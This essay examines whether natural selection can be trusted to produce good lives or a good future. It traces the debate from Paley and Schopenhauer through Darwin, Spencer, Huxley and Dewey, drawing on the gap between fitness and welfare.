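# Evolution, suffering and the question of which future would be good to live in

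## What natural selection does, and what is in dispute

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea in 1858. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) used it to explain how an organ as complex as the vertebrate eye could arise without a designer. The same process produced animals that can feel hunger, fear and pain, and people have argued since Darwin's time about what this implies for ethics. Some have seen evolution as progress and therefore expected its future results to be good. Others reply that a process driven by reproduction does not guarantee that wild nature is good now, or that a future which might be populated by greatly altered humans, copied minds or machines would be good.

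### Variation, heredity and reproduction

Perhaps the most cited short statement of the theory is in *The Units of Selection*, where the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in a given environment, and parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too. Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve while these conditions hold.

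*How Evolution Can Help Us Understand Wild Animal Welfare*, a talk by Graham from the research group Wild Animal Initiative, uses bears of different colours to show why each condition matters. If every bear is white, colour cannot make one bear more successful than another. If blue bears do better, but the only blue bear has been painted, its cubs will still be white. And if each bear leaves exactly one replacement like itself, the proportion of each colour does not change.

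Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that heredity can be weak, since offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble individuals picked at random. He also amends Lewontin's third condition so that it requires parents to pass on the trait, but not necessarily their fitness. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many children anyone has.

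Lewontin pointed out that natural selection doesn't require genes. Any entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits may evolve, whether the inheritance is genetic or cultural. They don't need to compete for anything scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in a surplus of broth and one divides faster, its share of the population will rise. Lewontin also described experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues let bare RNA molecules multiply in a test tube with the help of a copying enzyme. When the researchers added a chemical that hinders copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA would grow more than forty thousand times larger within an hour. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the ratio stayed the same.

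A gene can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it and their population. Lewontin's example is a group of gene variants in house mice. Males that carry one copy of such a variant pass it on in more than half of their working sperm, but mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant. A small population can become extinct when every mouse in it carries two copies of a variant that causes sterility.

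Customs can spread in a similar way. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect who reject birth control and whose women had nine children on average. Where the children keep the faith, the custom spreads as their numbers grow. Bostrom also considers "uploads", human minds that engineers would rebuild in software from a detailed brain scan. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and each copy would be identical to the original and need no childhood, so the population might double in days or less. Firms fit the pattern more loosely. They differ in how they hire, price and borrow, the profitable ones expand, and rivals imitate them, but few firms have offspring in the literal sense, and a new manager can change an inherited practice in a week.

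How far the theory extends is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples to Lewontin's conditions, including populations that evolve without meeting them and populations that meet them without evolving, and treats the application to cultural variants as unsettled. The ethical dispute needs only a modest part of the theory. Traits that pass from one bearer to the next at a higher rate than others tend to become more common for that reason, whatever else is true of them.

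### Fitness, welfare and sentience

Fitness is a variant's expected reproductive success in a given environment. If an organism's fitness were simply the number of offspring it left, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. Most philosophers of biology therefore treat fitness as a propensity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. A fit animal may be unlucky and leave no young, just as a fragile glass may never break. Two types with the same average number of offspring can also grow at different rates. A type that has two offspring every year multiplies fourfold in two years, while a type that alternates between one and three multiplies only threefold.

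The definition should also include the environment. Graham imagines brown ants that outbreed green ones until a predator arrives that spots brown more easily. The brown ants then lose their advantage, although they have not changed.

Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it, and sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Neither follows from fitness. Spiegelman's RNA molecules differed in fitness, but nobody supposes that they felt anything. Corporations can grow and spread, but Bostrom notes that people generally assume a corporation has no consciousness beyond that of the people in it, and value it only to the extent that it serves sentient beings. He also assigns zero fitness to supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who have vowed not to have children, but this does not show whether they enjoy their lives.

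Two animals can also have equal fitness even when many more of one's offspring die. Graham compares a rat that has many young, of which only one survives, with an elephant that has a single calf, which survives.

### Two types over a hundred generations

A small calculation shows how little welfare has to do with the result. Suppose a species contains two types. Type A lives pleasantly and type B lives painfully. Each breeds true, generations do not overlap, and B leaves 5 per cent more surviving offspring than A in every generation. The ratio of B to A then grows by a factor of 1.05 each time:

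B_t / A_t = (B_0 / A_0) × 1.05^t

If A and B start in equal numbers, B outnumbers A by about 2 to 1 after 14 generations, 11 to 1 after 50 and 131 to 1 after 100. At that point, about 75 animals in a habitat of 10,000 still live pleasantly. Even if B started with one animal for every million A's, it would equal A's numbers in about 283 generations, provided that bad luck did not wipe out the first few B's.

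The formula contains no term for how either life feels, so every figure would stay the same if A were the miserable type and B the contented one. Feelings can still affect breeding, through the number of young who survive. If pain makes B parents neglect their young, the 5 per cent figure already includes that loss. Suffering tends to become rarer when it lowers reproduction and to spread when it raises it. That suffering raises reproduction is a serious possibility, because a common working hypothesis, which Graham adopts with some caution, is that pain keeps animals alive by teaching them to avoid injury.

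The example is simplified. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that both divide into exactly two offspring, but at different speeds. If one type divides daily and the other every second day, after ten days one fast cell will have become 1,024 and one slow cell 32. Counting offspring per parent would miss this difference. A real advantage might also shrink as the type that has it became more common, and the population would then settle into a stable mixture in which the two types reproduce equally well. It would be a coincidence if the animals' lives also went best at that mixture.

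### The argument and what it opposes

The case against relying on evolution for good outcomes has four steps.

1. Selection responds to differences in reproduction. It responds to welfare only so far as welfare affects reproduction.
2. The record of selection on Earth contains vast suffering.
3. Nothing guarantees that what is fit in the future will also be good, either for those who have the fit traits or for anyone else.
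4. So nobody may presume that a future left to selection will be good.

The two-type example illustrates step 1, which follows from the definition of natural selection. Step 2 is an empirical claim. It rests on the enormous number of animals that starve, fall ill or are killed by predators, many before they can breed, and it depends on how many of those animals are sentient. It does not establish whether suffering exceeds happiness in nature. Step 2 is included to show that the gap between fitness and welfare actually occurs.

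Step 3 is the most open to criticism. Few things are guaranteed, so the lack of a guarantee is not by itself a reason for alarm. Someone who expects evolution to turn out well can accept steps 1 and 2 and still give a specific reason why fitness and welfare should go together from now on. For example, contented creatures may cooperate better, or laws may restrain those who gain by cruelty. The argument allows for such reasons, but the optimist has to supply and defend one, because selection itself does not provide one.

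It also does not support the prediction that the future will be bad. If the pleasant type had the 5 per cent advantage, the same formula would predict a habitat full of pleasant lives. Bostrom describes futures in which competition eliminates everything people value, but he explicitly does not claim they will happen, and he recommends an agnostic stance. Showing that bad outcomes are likely, rather than just that good ones may not be presumed, would require evidence about which traits will be fit, and the four steps contain none.

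The argument does oppose some shortcuts to optimism, including the inference from "natural" to "good". Graham has encountered this inference in the objection that people should not help wild animals because that would interfere with evolution, which leaves the fittest animals. Once fitness means reproductive success, it is hard to see why anyone should want more of it for its own sake. Levy's *The moral consequences of Darwinism* explains the view of Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's defender, that the confusion comes from the word "fittest", a technical term for what is most likely to survive and reproduce, which people mistake for "best". The products of selection may well be good, but something other than their fitness would have to make them so.

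People who feel no reverence for nature can still make a different mistake, which is to trust evolution's track record. Evolution has led from simple cells to creatures that love, joke and do science, and Bostrom calls the belief that this history gives good grounds for confidence the Panglossian view. Even if the history is good, it shows only which traits were fit in past environments. Spiegelman's two kinds of RNA kept pace with each other until a chemical was added to the tube, and nobody could have told from their earlier growth which one would then take over. A future of minds that copy themselves in moments would be a much larger change from the human past than the addition of one chemical was for the RNA.

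### The storm from the shore and from the boat

Another error is to treat an admirable process as one that is good to live under. People can easily make this error because the admiration can be well founded. Aesthetic appraisal judges something as an object of contemplation, by its beauty, grandeur or intricacy, while ethical appraisal judges it by what it does to those it affects and by whether there is reason to want it or prevent it.

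A storm at sea shows the difference. Someone watching from a cliff may find the waves and the light magnificent, while a fisherman in a small boat below may drown. The fisherman need not deny that the storm is grand, but if someone could calm the sea, its grandeur would be a poor reason to leave him in danger.

Philosophers have long written about watching danger from a safe place. Lucretius, in *On the Nature of Things*, calls it pleasant to watch from the shore while another person struggles in rough water. He adds that the pleasure comes from seeing what troubles one is free of, not from the other person's distress. Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement*, makes safety a condition of experiencing the sublime. Hurricanes and the raging ocean attract us "provided our own position is secure", but a person in real fear cannot judge them sublime. He calls the stormy ocean itself "horrible" and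 says the sublimity belongs to the spectator's mind.

Kant also complicates the contrast, because he thought that a feeling for the sublime draws on moral feeling. A person's two kinds of appraisal may therefore be less separate than the definitions suggest. Still, the moral feeling Kant had in mind concerns the spectator's own dignity in the face of nature's power, not how things are going for the people in the water.

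A person can also admire something dangerous while close to it. Bullough, in *'Psychical Distance' as a Factor in Art and as an Aesthetic Principle*, used a fog at sea as his illustration and remarked that most people find it acutely unpleasant, which leaves room for a passenger who admires the fog while the ship is still in it. Such a passenger attends to how the fog looks and puts aside, for a while, what it might do to the ship. People can attend to evolution in the same way, and biologists often do so with good reason. The variant that spreads through the sperm of house mice is an ingenious mechanism to study. To judge whether its spread is a good thing, we have to consider the harm again, including the mice that it kills or makes sterile.

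## Before 1880: from a happy creation to Darwin's doubts

Half a century before the *Origin*, the English clergyman William Paley took the happiness of animals as evidence for the goodness of God. Most of his *Natural Theology* (1802) argues that the intricate parts of living things must have had a designer. But a designer might be cruel or indifferent, so Paley added a chapter on God's goodness, in which he tried to show that animals' lives go well.

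### Paley's happy world

Paley argued that contrivances in nature nearly always have a beneficial purpose. He wrote that teeth "are contrived to eat, not to ache", and that no anatomist had ever found an organ whose function was to cause pain or disease. He also argued that God gave animals more pleasure than they needed. Hunger alone could make an animal eat, so Paley could explain the taste of a peach only by the benevolence of the Creator. This second argument matters because Paley conceded that the organs an animal needs to stay alive don't strictly prove that its maker is good, since a malevolent creator would have had to supply them too.

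"It is a happy world after all," William Paley wrote, citing what he had seen on his walks as evidence. Newborn flies darted about without apparent purpose. Young shrimps leapt from the edge of an ebbing tide in such numbers that they looked like a bank of mist, and he had no doubt that each was enjoying itself. Aphids sucked at plants all day, and he asked what except gratification could keep them there so long. Hunger could also keep them there, and his evidence has the same weakness throughout, because he inferred pleasure from activity without ruling out other causes.

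He had a better argument, based on what people notice. Friends ask about an illness and talk about a misfortune because such things are unusual, and if misery were the rule, people would remark on good health instead. This reasoning is sound enough for neighbours, whose ordinary days we see, but much weaker for newly hatched fish, because hardly anyone sees how they die.

Paley thought that predation was the hardest case for him. He couldn't call the deaths a side effect, because claws, fangs and spiders' webs are plainly made for killing. Venom troubled him less. Only 32 of the 218 snake species that Linnaeus had described were poisonous, and a venomous bite might be kinder to a frog than being swallowed alive. For predation in general he gave three defences:

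- Every animal has to die somehow. A wild animal that escaped its predators would usually waste away from age and hunger, with nobody to feed it.
- The hunt gives predators occupation and pleasure, and their prey suffer little from fear between attacks because they cannot reflect on the danger. A hare has many enemies and is still "as playful an animal as any other".
- Animals produce far more young than the world can feed. Paley called this "superfecundity" and noted that a single cod spawns more eggs in a season than England had inhabitants. Such fertility lets a species fill empty ground quickly, but without predators any one species would overrun the earth or eat the food of the rest.

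He supported the third defence by pointing out that animals in more danger produce more young. An elephant has one calf while a butterfly lays six hundred eggs, and there are a million herrings for every shark.

Paley explains well why heavy predation and high fertility occur together, but he is less successful in defending the arrangement. His first defence compares a quick death with a slow decline in old age, but most of the butterfly's six hundred offspring would never have come near old age. His third explains why so many must die once so many have been born, but not why a benevolent designer would create the surplus. Paley's answer was that fertility keeps the world full of living things, but this is a benefit only if their lives are mostly good.

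### Schopenhauer on looking and being

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer attacked optimism of this kind in the second volume of *The World as Will and Representation* (1844). His main target was Leibniz, who had argued that ours is the best of all possible worlds. In chapter 46, Schopenhauer imagines an optimist telling him to open his eyes to the beauty of the world, with its sunshine, mountains, streams, plants and animals. Schopenhauer asks in return whether the world is a peep-show. He grants that these things are beautiful to look at, but says that "to be them is something quite different".

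The remark is brief, but it contains an argument:

1. The optimist offers the beauty of natural things as a reason to think that life in this world is good for those who have it.
2. The beauty of an animal is something that an onlooker finds in it.
3. Whether the animal's life is good for the animal depends on what it undergoes.
4. An animal that undergoes terrible things can still be beautiful to an onlooker.
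5. So the beauty of an animal does not show that its life is good for it.

Beauty is an unreliable sign of welfare. An optimist might point out that a glossy coat and lively movements often indicate health, but then the evidence of welfare is the animal's health, not its beauty. A spider's web in the morning sun is just as beautiful with a live fly in it. Schopenhauer's argument does cover less than his list suggests, because the contrast between looking at something and being it applies only to creatures that can feel, and as far as anyone knows, mountains feel nothing.

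Schopenhauer gave a similar answer to people who admire the order of the world, in which the planets don't collide and land and sea stay apart. He said that no world could last without some such order. Paley had conceded much the same point about the organs necessary for life.

None of this refutes Paley, who inferred what it was like to be a shrimp from how shrimps behave, not from their beauty. To answer him, Schopenhauer had to argue directly that the lives of sentient creatures are bad, and his several arguments for this are weaker than his remark about the peep-show. He held that we feel pain itself, whereas well-being is only the absence of pain or want. We feel hunger, for example, but stop feeling the food once we swallow it. Yet Paley's peach can delight someone who wasn't hungry. He also held that a thousand happy lives could never make up for the agony of one, so there was no need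 to ask whether good outweighs evil. This is a moral principle, and anyone who rejects it still has to weigh the good against the evil.

Schopenhauer's boldest claim was that this is the worst of all possible worlds. He argued that animals have barely enough strength and organs to stay alive, so a slightly worse world could not continue. Paley had written of nature that "her species never fail", whereas Schopenhauer pointed to fossils of extinct animals as the remains of slightly worse worlds that had therefore ended. But he confused what keeps a species going with what makes its members' lives go well. If animals suffered more and just as many of their young survived, the world would be worse but could still continue.

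### Mill on following nature

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in his essay *Nature*, asked whether the word "natural" should ever count as praise or as guidance. He wrote most of it in 1853 and 1854, before the *Origin*, and it appeared after his death in *Three Essays on Religion* (1874). He separated two senses of "nature". In the first, nature is everything that exists or happens, including what people do. A ship, for example, floats by the same laws as a fallen tree. In the second, nature is only what happens without deliberate human action.

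In the first sense, nobody can fail to follow nature, so advising people to follow it is empty. A person who eats food and a person who swallows poison both conform to natural laws. Mill thought that people who give this advice may really mean that we should study nature, which is more sensible. For example, someone crossing a narrow bridge without a parapet should pay attention to the laws of balance. But this is only prudence, and it is as useful to a murderer as to a doctor.

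In the second sense, the advice is absurd, because the purpose of action is to change what would otherwise happen. People who dig, plough, build or wear clothes all interfere with the spontaneous course of things. The advice is also immoral. Mill lists ways that natural causes kill people, among them burning, starving, freezing and crushing, and remarks that nearly everything for which we hang or imprison one another is among "nature's every day performances". If happening in nature were a sufficient reason to do something, we would have a reason to torture. Mill asks, "If not all things, why anything?" If only some natural events deserve imitation, we need another standard to pick them out.

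Mill writes as if nature were a criminal, but his argument does not require a hurricane to intend harm. It requires only that a person who acted in the same way would do wrong. Human kindness is also natural in Mill's first sense, but so is cruelty, so we cannot choose between them by asking which is natural.

Defenders of nature often answered that these horrors serve good ends. Mill replied that this was beside the point, since nobody believes that good would come of our copying them. He added that nobody consistently believes the horrors serve good ends either, because if Providence had sent disease and bad weather for our good, it would be impious to drain an unhealthy marsh, cure a toothache or put up an umbrella. He accepted that good sometimes comes out of evil, but noted that this is true of crimes too. People believed that the Great Fire had made London healthier, and it would have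 done so equally if arsonists had lit it. More often, he thought, evil leads to further evil, as when one illness leaves the body more vulnerable to another.

Mill also tried to explain why people are reluctant to judge nature. A hurricane, a precipice or the night sky makes human affairs seem so small that criticising nature feels presumptuous. He attributed this awe to sheer size and power, and thought it closer to terror than to any moral emotion. People can feel it just as strongly towards a power that does harm. Those in whom awe produces admiration, he wrote, "may be aesthetically developed, but they are morally uncultivated". By admiration he meant the recognition of excellence, so this harsh judgement applies to people who think well of something because it overwhelms them, not to those who are simply awed by a storm.

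The essay is much less informative about whether wild animals have good lives, because most of the victims in Mill's catalogue are human. He did conclude that no just and benevolent being would have made the natural order as an example for rational creatures to follow. If such a being had made it, Mill thought, it must have deliberately left it imperfect for people to improve.

### Darwin's conflicting statements

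Darwin, like Paley, started from the surplus of young. In the introduction to the *Origin*, he wrote that many more individuals are born than can survive, and described the struggle for existence as the doctrine of Malthus applied to all animals and plants. Thomas Malthus, an economist, had argued that human population tends to outrun food. For Paley, predators removed the surplus and kept the system in order. In Darwin's theory, the differences between individuals that die early and those that breed produce the adaptations Paley admired, so the early deaths are part of the process that made the eye.

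Darwin gave quite different impressions of how bad this was. In a letter to J. D. Hooker of 13 July 1856, he exclaimed that a chaplain to the Devil could fill a book with nature's works, which he called "clumsy, wasteful, blundering" and "horridly cruel". The examples that prompted this outburst were of waste, although he also used the word "cruel" and people often quote the line as a verdict on predators and parasites. He had just told Hooker, a botanist, about asking Huxley whether certain jelly-like sea animals could take in sperm through the mouth with the water. Huxley's answer had reminded him of how plants waste pollen.

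Three years later, Darwin ended the *Origin*'s chapter on the struggle for existence by consoling his readers. He wrote that the war of nature has pauses, that animals feel no fear, that death usually comes quickly, and that the healthy and happy survive and multiply. Paley had said something similar about the hare, but he denied only that animals feel dread between attacks and accepted that they suffer during them. Darwin's last point also offers consolation only about the animals that survive.

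Near the end of the book, Darwin went further and wrote that because natural selection works only for the good of each being, all bodily and mental endowments will tend to progress towards perfection. Here "good" can mean little more than what helps an animal survive and leave offspring, and selection doesn't reliably achieve even that, as the harmful gene variants in house mice show. Selection also couldn't be working for the good of the many individuals it eliminates.

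Darwin qualified the claim about progress in a letter to Asa Gray on 22 May 1860. He wrote that, judging by his correspondence, the most serious omission in the *Origin* was his failure to explain that simple organisms still exist because forms of life do not necessarily advance. He added this explanation to the third edition in 1861.

The same letter contains his best-known statement about suffering. Gray, an American botanist, believed that God had designed the course of evolution. Darwin told him that he could not see the evidence of design and beneficence that others did, because there seemed to be "too much misery in the world". He could not believe that a good and all-powerful God had deliberately created the ichneumon wasps, whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars. Paley had defended the wasp's sting as good for the wasp, and could have said the same of the larva's feeding, but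 Darwin was troubled by the harm to the caterpillar.

Yet Darwin couldn't accept that the universe, and human nature in particular, was the result of brute force. He was inclined to think that God had designed the general laws and left the details to chance, though he said this did not satisfy him at all. He also suggested in the letter that the laws might come from an omniscient creator "who foresaw every future event & consequence", but such a creator would have foreseen what happens to the caterpillars, even without specifically intending it. Darwin repeatedly called himself bewildered. Gray was not persuaded and, according to Indiana University Libraries, went on arguing that evolution was proof of divine design.

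### Would miserable animals fail to breed?

Darwin discusses the balance between happiness and misery most carefully in *The autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958), most of which he wrote in 1876 for his children, with no thought of publication. He judged that "happiness decidedly prevails", though he admitted that this would be very difficult to prove. This need not contradict his letter to Gray, because a world can contain more happiness than misery and still contain far more misery than a good and all-powerful creator would allow.

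Darwin thought that natural selection made the judgement more plausible. If all the members of a species habitually suffered extremely, they would neglect to breed, and he saw no reason to believe that this had happened often, if at all. He also argued that both pain and pleasure can make an animal do what it needs to, but long-lasting pain depresses it and saps its energy, while pleasure can continue without doing so. Selection should therefore have produced animals that are usually guided by pleasure. This also offers an answer to Paley's question about the peach. An animal that enjoys its food has a further reason to eat, so selection can explain the enjoyment without a benevolent designer.

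The argument from breeding implies that a species whose members were all in constant agony, and too distressed to mate or feed their young, would soon disappear. But a species can persist even if its members are moderately miserable most of the time, as long as they still breed. An animal can also suffer a great deal after its last offspring has become independent, when its suffering no longer affects how many descendants it leaves.

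Its main weakness concerns the animals that never breed. Suppose each female butterfly lays Paley's six hundred eggs and the population stays the same size. On average, two of the six hundred survive to breed, and 598 die first. The species continues as long as those two reproduce, whatever happens to the others. A caterpillar that a wasp larva eats from the inside is certainly too badly hurt to breed, but its species survives because other caterpillars escape.

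The argument about motives has the same limitation. Pleasure may well be the usual guide for an animal that lives for months or years, but an animal that starves soon after hatching has little time for pleasure or anything else to guide it.

Suppose that caterpillars can feel, and that one in ten of the 598 that die early, or about sixty, live long enough to suffer. For happiness to balance suffering, the happiness of each of the two survivors would have to be about thirty times as great as the suffering of each of the sixty. Darwin could still be right that happiness prevails, because nearly all the young may die as eggs or die too quickly to suffer much, and some may have pleasant lives before they die. But two butterflies would survive to breed in either case, so we cannot tell from the species' survival whether happiness or suffering prevails.

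## 1850 to 1961: whether evolution gives a standard of progress

Darwin thought happiness outweighed misery in nature, but admitted this would be hard to prove. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer was much more confident. His *Social Statics*, published at the end of 1850 but dated 1851, has a chapter called "The Evanescence of Evil" that traces all evil to a mismatch between a living thing and its conditions. Living things adapt, as a blacksmith's arm grows stronger with use, so Spencer expected the mismatches to shrink and evil to vanish in time. He called progress a necessity rather than an accident. He seems to have become less certain later, since the contents list of *Social Statics, abridged and revised* (1892) gives the chapter's title as "The Evanescence [? Diminution] of Evil".

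The wasps that troubled Darwin are a problem for this argument. Their larvae are very well adapted to their conditions, but they live by eating caterpillars alive. When wasps become better at finding caterpillars, more caterpillars die, and when caterpillars become better at escaping, more larvae starve. Both could go on adapting for ever without reducing the evil.

### Spencer's premises

Spencer dealt with conflicts of this kind in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). By then he had accepted natural selection and given it the name "survival of the fittest". His argument runs roughly as follows:

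1. Conduct consists of acts adjusted to ends, and it is more evolved when the adjustments are more numerous and effective. A microscopic animal swims at random into food or into something's mouth, while an elephant finds food at a distance, defends itself and brushes flies off its back with a branch.
2. More evolved conduct produces more life, if we measure life by its "breadth" as well as its length. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish, but much less goes on in it.
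3. Conduct cannot be fully evolved while creatures live by harming one another. It reaches its limit only in a permanently peaceful society, where people pursue their ends without hindering others and help them too.
4. People already call conduct good when it serves the life of the person acting, of their children or of others. Good conduct is therefore the relatively more evolved conduct.

Spencer pointed out that the last step assumes that life is worth living. Anyone who thinks life is a misfortune should condemn whatever prolongs it. So the argument also needs the premise that life brings more pleasure than pain.

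The book's argument from selection bears most directly on this premise. Spencer wrote that pleasure is a feeling we try to keep and pain is one we try to get rid of. A species that enjoyed what injured it and disliked what kept it alive would soon disappear, so in the surviving species pleasure must, on average, accompany acts that sustain life. He knew that drunkards enjoy what harms them, but he thought such cases were temporary. Human feelings had evolved in small warring bands and had not yet caught up with settled, peaceful work, partly because societies still went to war.

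Spencer's theory explains why feelings usually steer animals in a useful direction. But hunger, cold and fear could do that with relief as the only reward, so a life that fits the theory could still contain more pain than pleasure. Spencer also faces Darwin's difficulty about the young that never breed, since he estimated that a cod has to spawn a million eggs for two to reach breeding age.

Spencer's early politics show what could follow from trusting evolution. In *Social Statics*, he wrote that if people are not "sufficiently complete to live, they die, and it is best they should die" (quoted in Fieser 2001, *Evolution and Ethics*). Spencer was opposing state aid, and never proposed that anyone should kill the weak. He later wrote that we have a duty to help the sick and the poor, which Fieser notes he justified by its effect on happiness.

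### Huxley on gladiators, lichens and a garden

Thomas Henry Huxley was Spencer's friend, but he had opposed this kind of politics since 1871, when he defended a role for the state in education (Gertrude Himmelfarb, *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited*, The New Atlantis). His larger objection was to treating evolution as a moral guide at all. *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation* (Goslee, 2004) highlights an 1887 passage in which Huxley imagined a spectator with perfect intelligence and taste who could not feel pain. To this spectator, the universe would look like a kaleidoscope making one exquisite pattern after another, with sentient creatures as specks caught between the bits of glass. Schopenhauer had made a similar point about the peep-show. Huxley's spectator is right about the beauty, and sees nothing wrong only because it cannot suffer.

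In his 1888 essay *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society*, T. H. Huxley compared the animal world to a gladiators' show. The creatures are "fairly well treated, and set to fight", and the strongest, swiftest and most cunning live to fight again. Huxley granted that their skill was wonderful, but added that a spectator would have to shut his eyes to miss the suffering of winners and losers alike. He argued that if we praise nature for the deer's speed, we have to blame it for the wolf's ability to track the deer. He thought the praise and blame cancel out, so he concluded that nature is "non-moral" rather than wicked. This is reasonable because nature has no intentions, but a process without a moral character can still have terrible results for animals such as the deer.

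Huxley made his fullest attack in *Evolution and Ethics*, his 1893 Romanes Lecture at Oxford. He thought it likely that sympathy and conscience had evolved. But greed and cruelty had evolved too, and the thief "follows nature" just as much as the philanthropist. Huxley argued that knowing how these tendencies arose therefore gives us no new reason to prefer some to others. Similarly, he expected scientists to explain one day how our aesthetic sense evolved, but he thought the explanation would neither strengthen nor weaken the intuition that one thing is beautiful and another ugly.

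The comparison needs a slight qualification, because explaining a judgement can sometimes undermine it. A man who realises that he admires a painting only because he owns it has some reason to doubt his judgement. But the explanation alone does not show whether the painting is any good, so he has to look at it again.

Huxley then turned to a fallacy that he found throughout the "ethics of evolution". Because plants and animals have, on the whole, become more highly organised through the survival of the fittest, people infer that human society should rely on the same process to perfect itself. Huxley blamed this inference on confusing "fittest" with "best", and replied that what is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest might be lichens, diatoms (microscopic algae) and the microbes that turn snow red. If it grew hotter, the Thames valley might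 support only the kinds of creature that live in tropical jungles. Selection would work in the same way in both cases, so anyone who took "fittest" to mean "best" would have to change their mind about which organisms were best as the climate changed.

Huxley had shown that what is fit need not be good, but he went on to claim that virtue is "in all respects" opposed to the conduct that succeeds in the struggle for existence. Social progress, he said, means checking the "cosmic process" at every step and replacing it with an "ethical process", which aims to fit as many people as possible to survive. His example of the lichens doesn't support this stronger claim, because it shows only that fitness and goodness can differ, not that they always do.

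In 1894, after reviewers had attacked the lecture, Huxley added a long introduction, the *Prolegomena*, which used his garden to explain the opposition between evolution and ethics. A few years earlier the plot had been wild, covered with the plants fittest to grow there. A gardener cleared them, brought in plants that he found useful or beautiful, put up a wall, and changed the soil, light and moisture to suit them. If he stopped working, the wall would crumble and the weeds would return. Selection continues in a garden, but the gardener changes the fitness function, the rule by which an environment determines which variants multiply. In a human society, much of this change comes from laws and institutions.

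Huxley extended the analogy to a colony in Tasmania under an administrator as far above the settlers as people are above cattle. The administrator gives them houses, roads, medicine and laws against taking from the weak. Their numbers grow until he has too many people, as a gardener has too many plants. Huxley opposed solving this by weeding out people. He thought nobody was wise enough to choose who should go, and feared that a society that got used to such choices would destroy the sympathy that held it together.

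Huxley's garden is better than the wild plot by the gardener's standard of use and beauty, but that standard doesn't measure what is good for the plants. A society needs a standard of what is good for the people in it. Huxley could not get one from gardening or evolution, so he still had to supply it.

### Whether the gardener is part of nature

Most reviewers of the lecture objected that Huxley had split humanity from nature. Spencer asked in 1893 what had produced ethical human beings, if not the cosmic process. Huxley had conceded this in a note to the lecture, where he wrote that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of the cosmic process, as the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast is part of the engine. One anonymous reviewer replied that a governor limits the engine's speed to make it work well, and asked why the governor should oppose the whole machine.

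The critic and historian Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), argued that Huxley had also misdescribed the struggle. Wolves that ate every sheep would starve, so wolves depend on the survival of sheep as a species even while they eat them. Stephen called this a "tacit alliance". Within a species the alliances are closer. A bird that deserts her nest avoids many dangers, but if all birds did so the species would die out in a generation. On his account, human morality began when people extended such alliances from the family to the tribe and then to the state. People also came to care about others for their own sake. Stephen accepted that this concern was a new principle, but thought it gave people a new motive for conduct that had always been useful to the species. He therefore called morality a development of the cosmic process, not a reversal of it.

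As history, this is more plausible than Huxley's account. But it makes the growth of alliances look more reassuring than it is, because an alliance can treat its members well while crowding out everyone else. In a passage Goslee quotes, Stephen asked whether it was better for a country to hold a million "red men" or twenty million "civilized whites". He disowned the methods the Spanish and English had used to exterminate people, but he maintained that the "fittest race" would have spread anyway. His history of cooperation does not settle whether it would have spread, or the separate question of whether that would have been a good thing.

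The Scottish philosopher Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), took a position between Huxley and these critics. If "nature" means everything there is, humans belong to it and Huxley was technically wrong. Mill had distinguished this sense from a narrower one forty years earlier. Seth thought that evolutionists include humans in nature in the wide sense and then judge them by the standards of the narrow one, as if animal behaviour could settle questions about marriage. The French writer Ernest Renan had remarked that nature does not care whether a man is chaste, and Seth approved of Matthew Arnold's reply that *human* nature cares a great deal. Seth also used the example of the lichens. He argued that if a change of climate stripped people of their ethical qualities one by one, a consistent evolutionist could not call this a decline, since whatever survived would be best because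 it survived.

Huxley's own answer, in the *Prolegomena*, was that two hands can pull against each other although they belong to one body. That is enough to meet Spencer's question, since a doctor can oppose a virus even though both are products of evolution. But Huxley had to say by what standard he preferred one product to another. Oxford Magazine's *The Romanes Lecture* noted that he appealed to intuition, and called him an intuitionist, someone who holds that we know some moral truths directly. It hinted that if one part of nature can judge the rest to be bad, we may draw conclusions about where both came from, and added that Huxley would no doubt decline to follow. He could consistently decline, because people can know that cruelty is bad without knowing why the universe contains creatures able to recognise it.

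### Fitness in a society

In *Evolution and Ethics*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1898) accepted the garden analogy but argued that the gardener uses some parts of nature, such as sunlight and water, to control others, and so does not set himself against nature as a whole. Dewey also accepted that fitness depends on the conditions, and pointed out that the conditions of human life include other people, with their institutions, habits and ideals. A tiger's ruthlessness might be fit in a jungle but unfit in a town. He concluded that whoever is fittest for the *whole* of the existing conditions is also ethically the best, and that the unfit person is "practically the anti-social" one.

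Dewey supported this with an imaginary speech by the leader of an early human group that is considering killing its sick and old members so that it can fight its rivals better. The leader argues that caring for them will teach the group foresight and thrift, and will bind its members so closely that no group without such ties could defeat it. Kindness would then be good for survival as well as right.

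Sometimes this is surely true, but the leader's speech gives the group no reason to keep the sick alive in a year when doing so does not benefit the group. Whether the fit are also the good, as Dewey holds, also depends on the society. Under a government that rewards informers, a person who betrays neighbours may do very well and an honest one may go to prison. Dewey could answer that such a government is badly adapted to the wider world and will fall, and he did say that we must judge fitness by future conditions as well as present ones. But some cruel institutions have lasted for centuries, and we call them cruel without waiting for them to collapse.

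Dewey also pointed out that Huxley seemed to contradict himself by holding that the struggle for existence had largely ended within civilised societies while calling it a powerful enemy of morality. Huxley has a fairly good reply, since aggressive impulses that selection produced in one environment can persist after the environment has changed. Spencer had said much the same about the feelings people inherited from warring bands.

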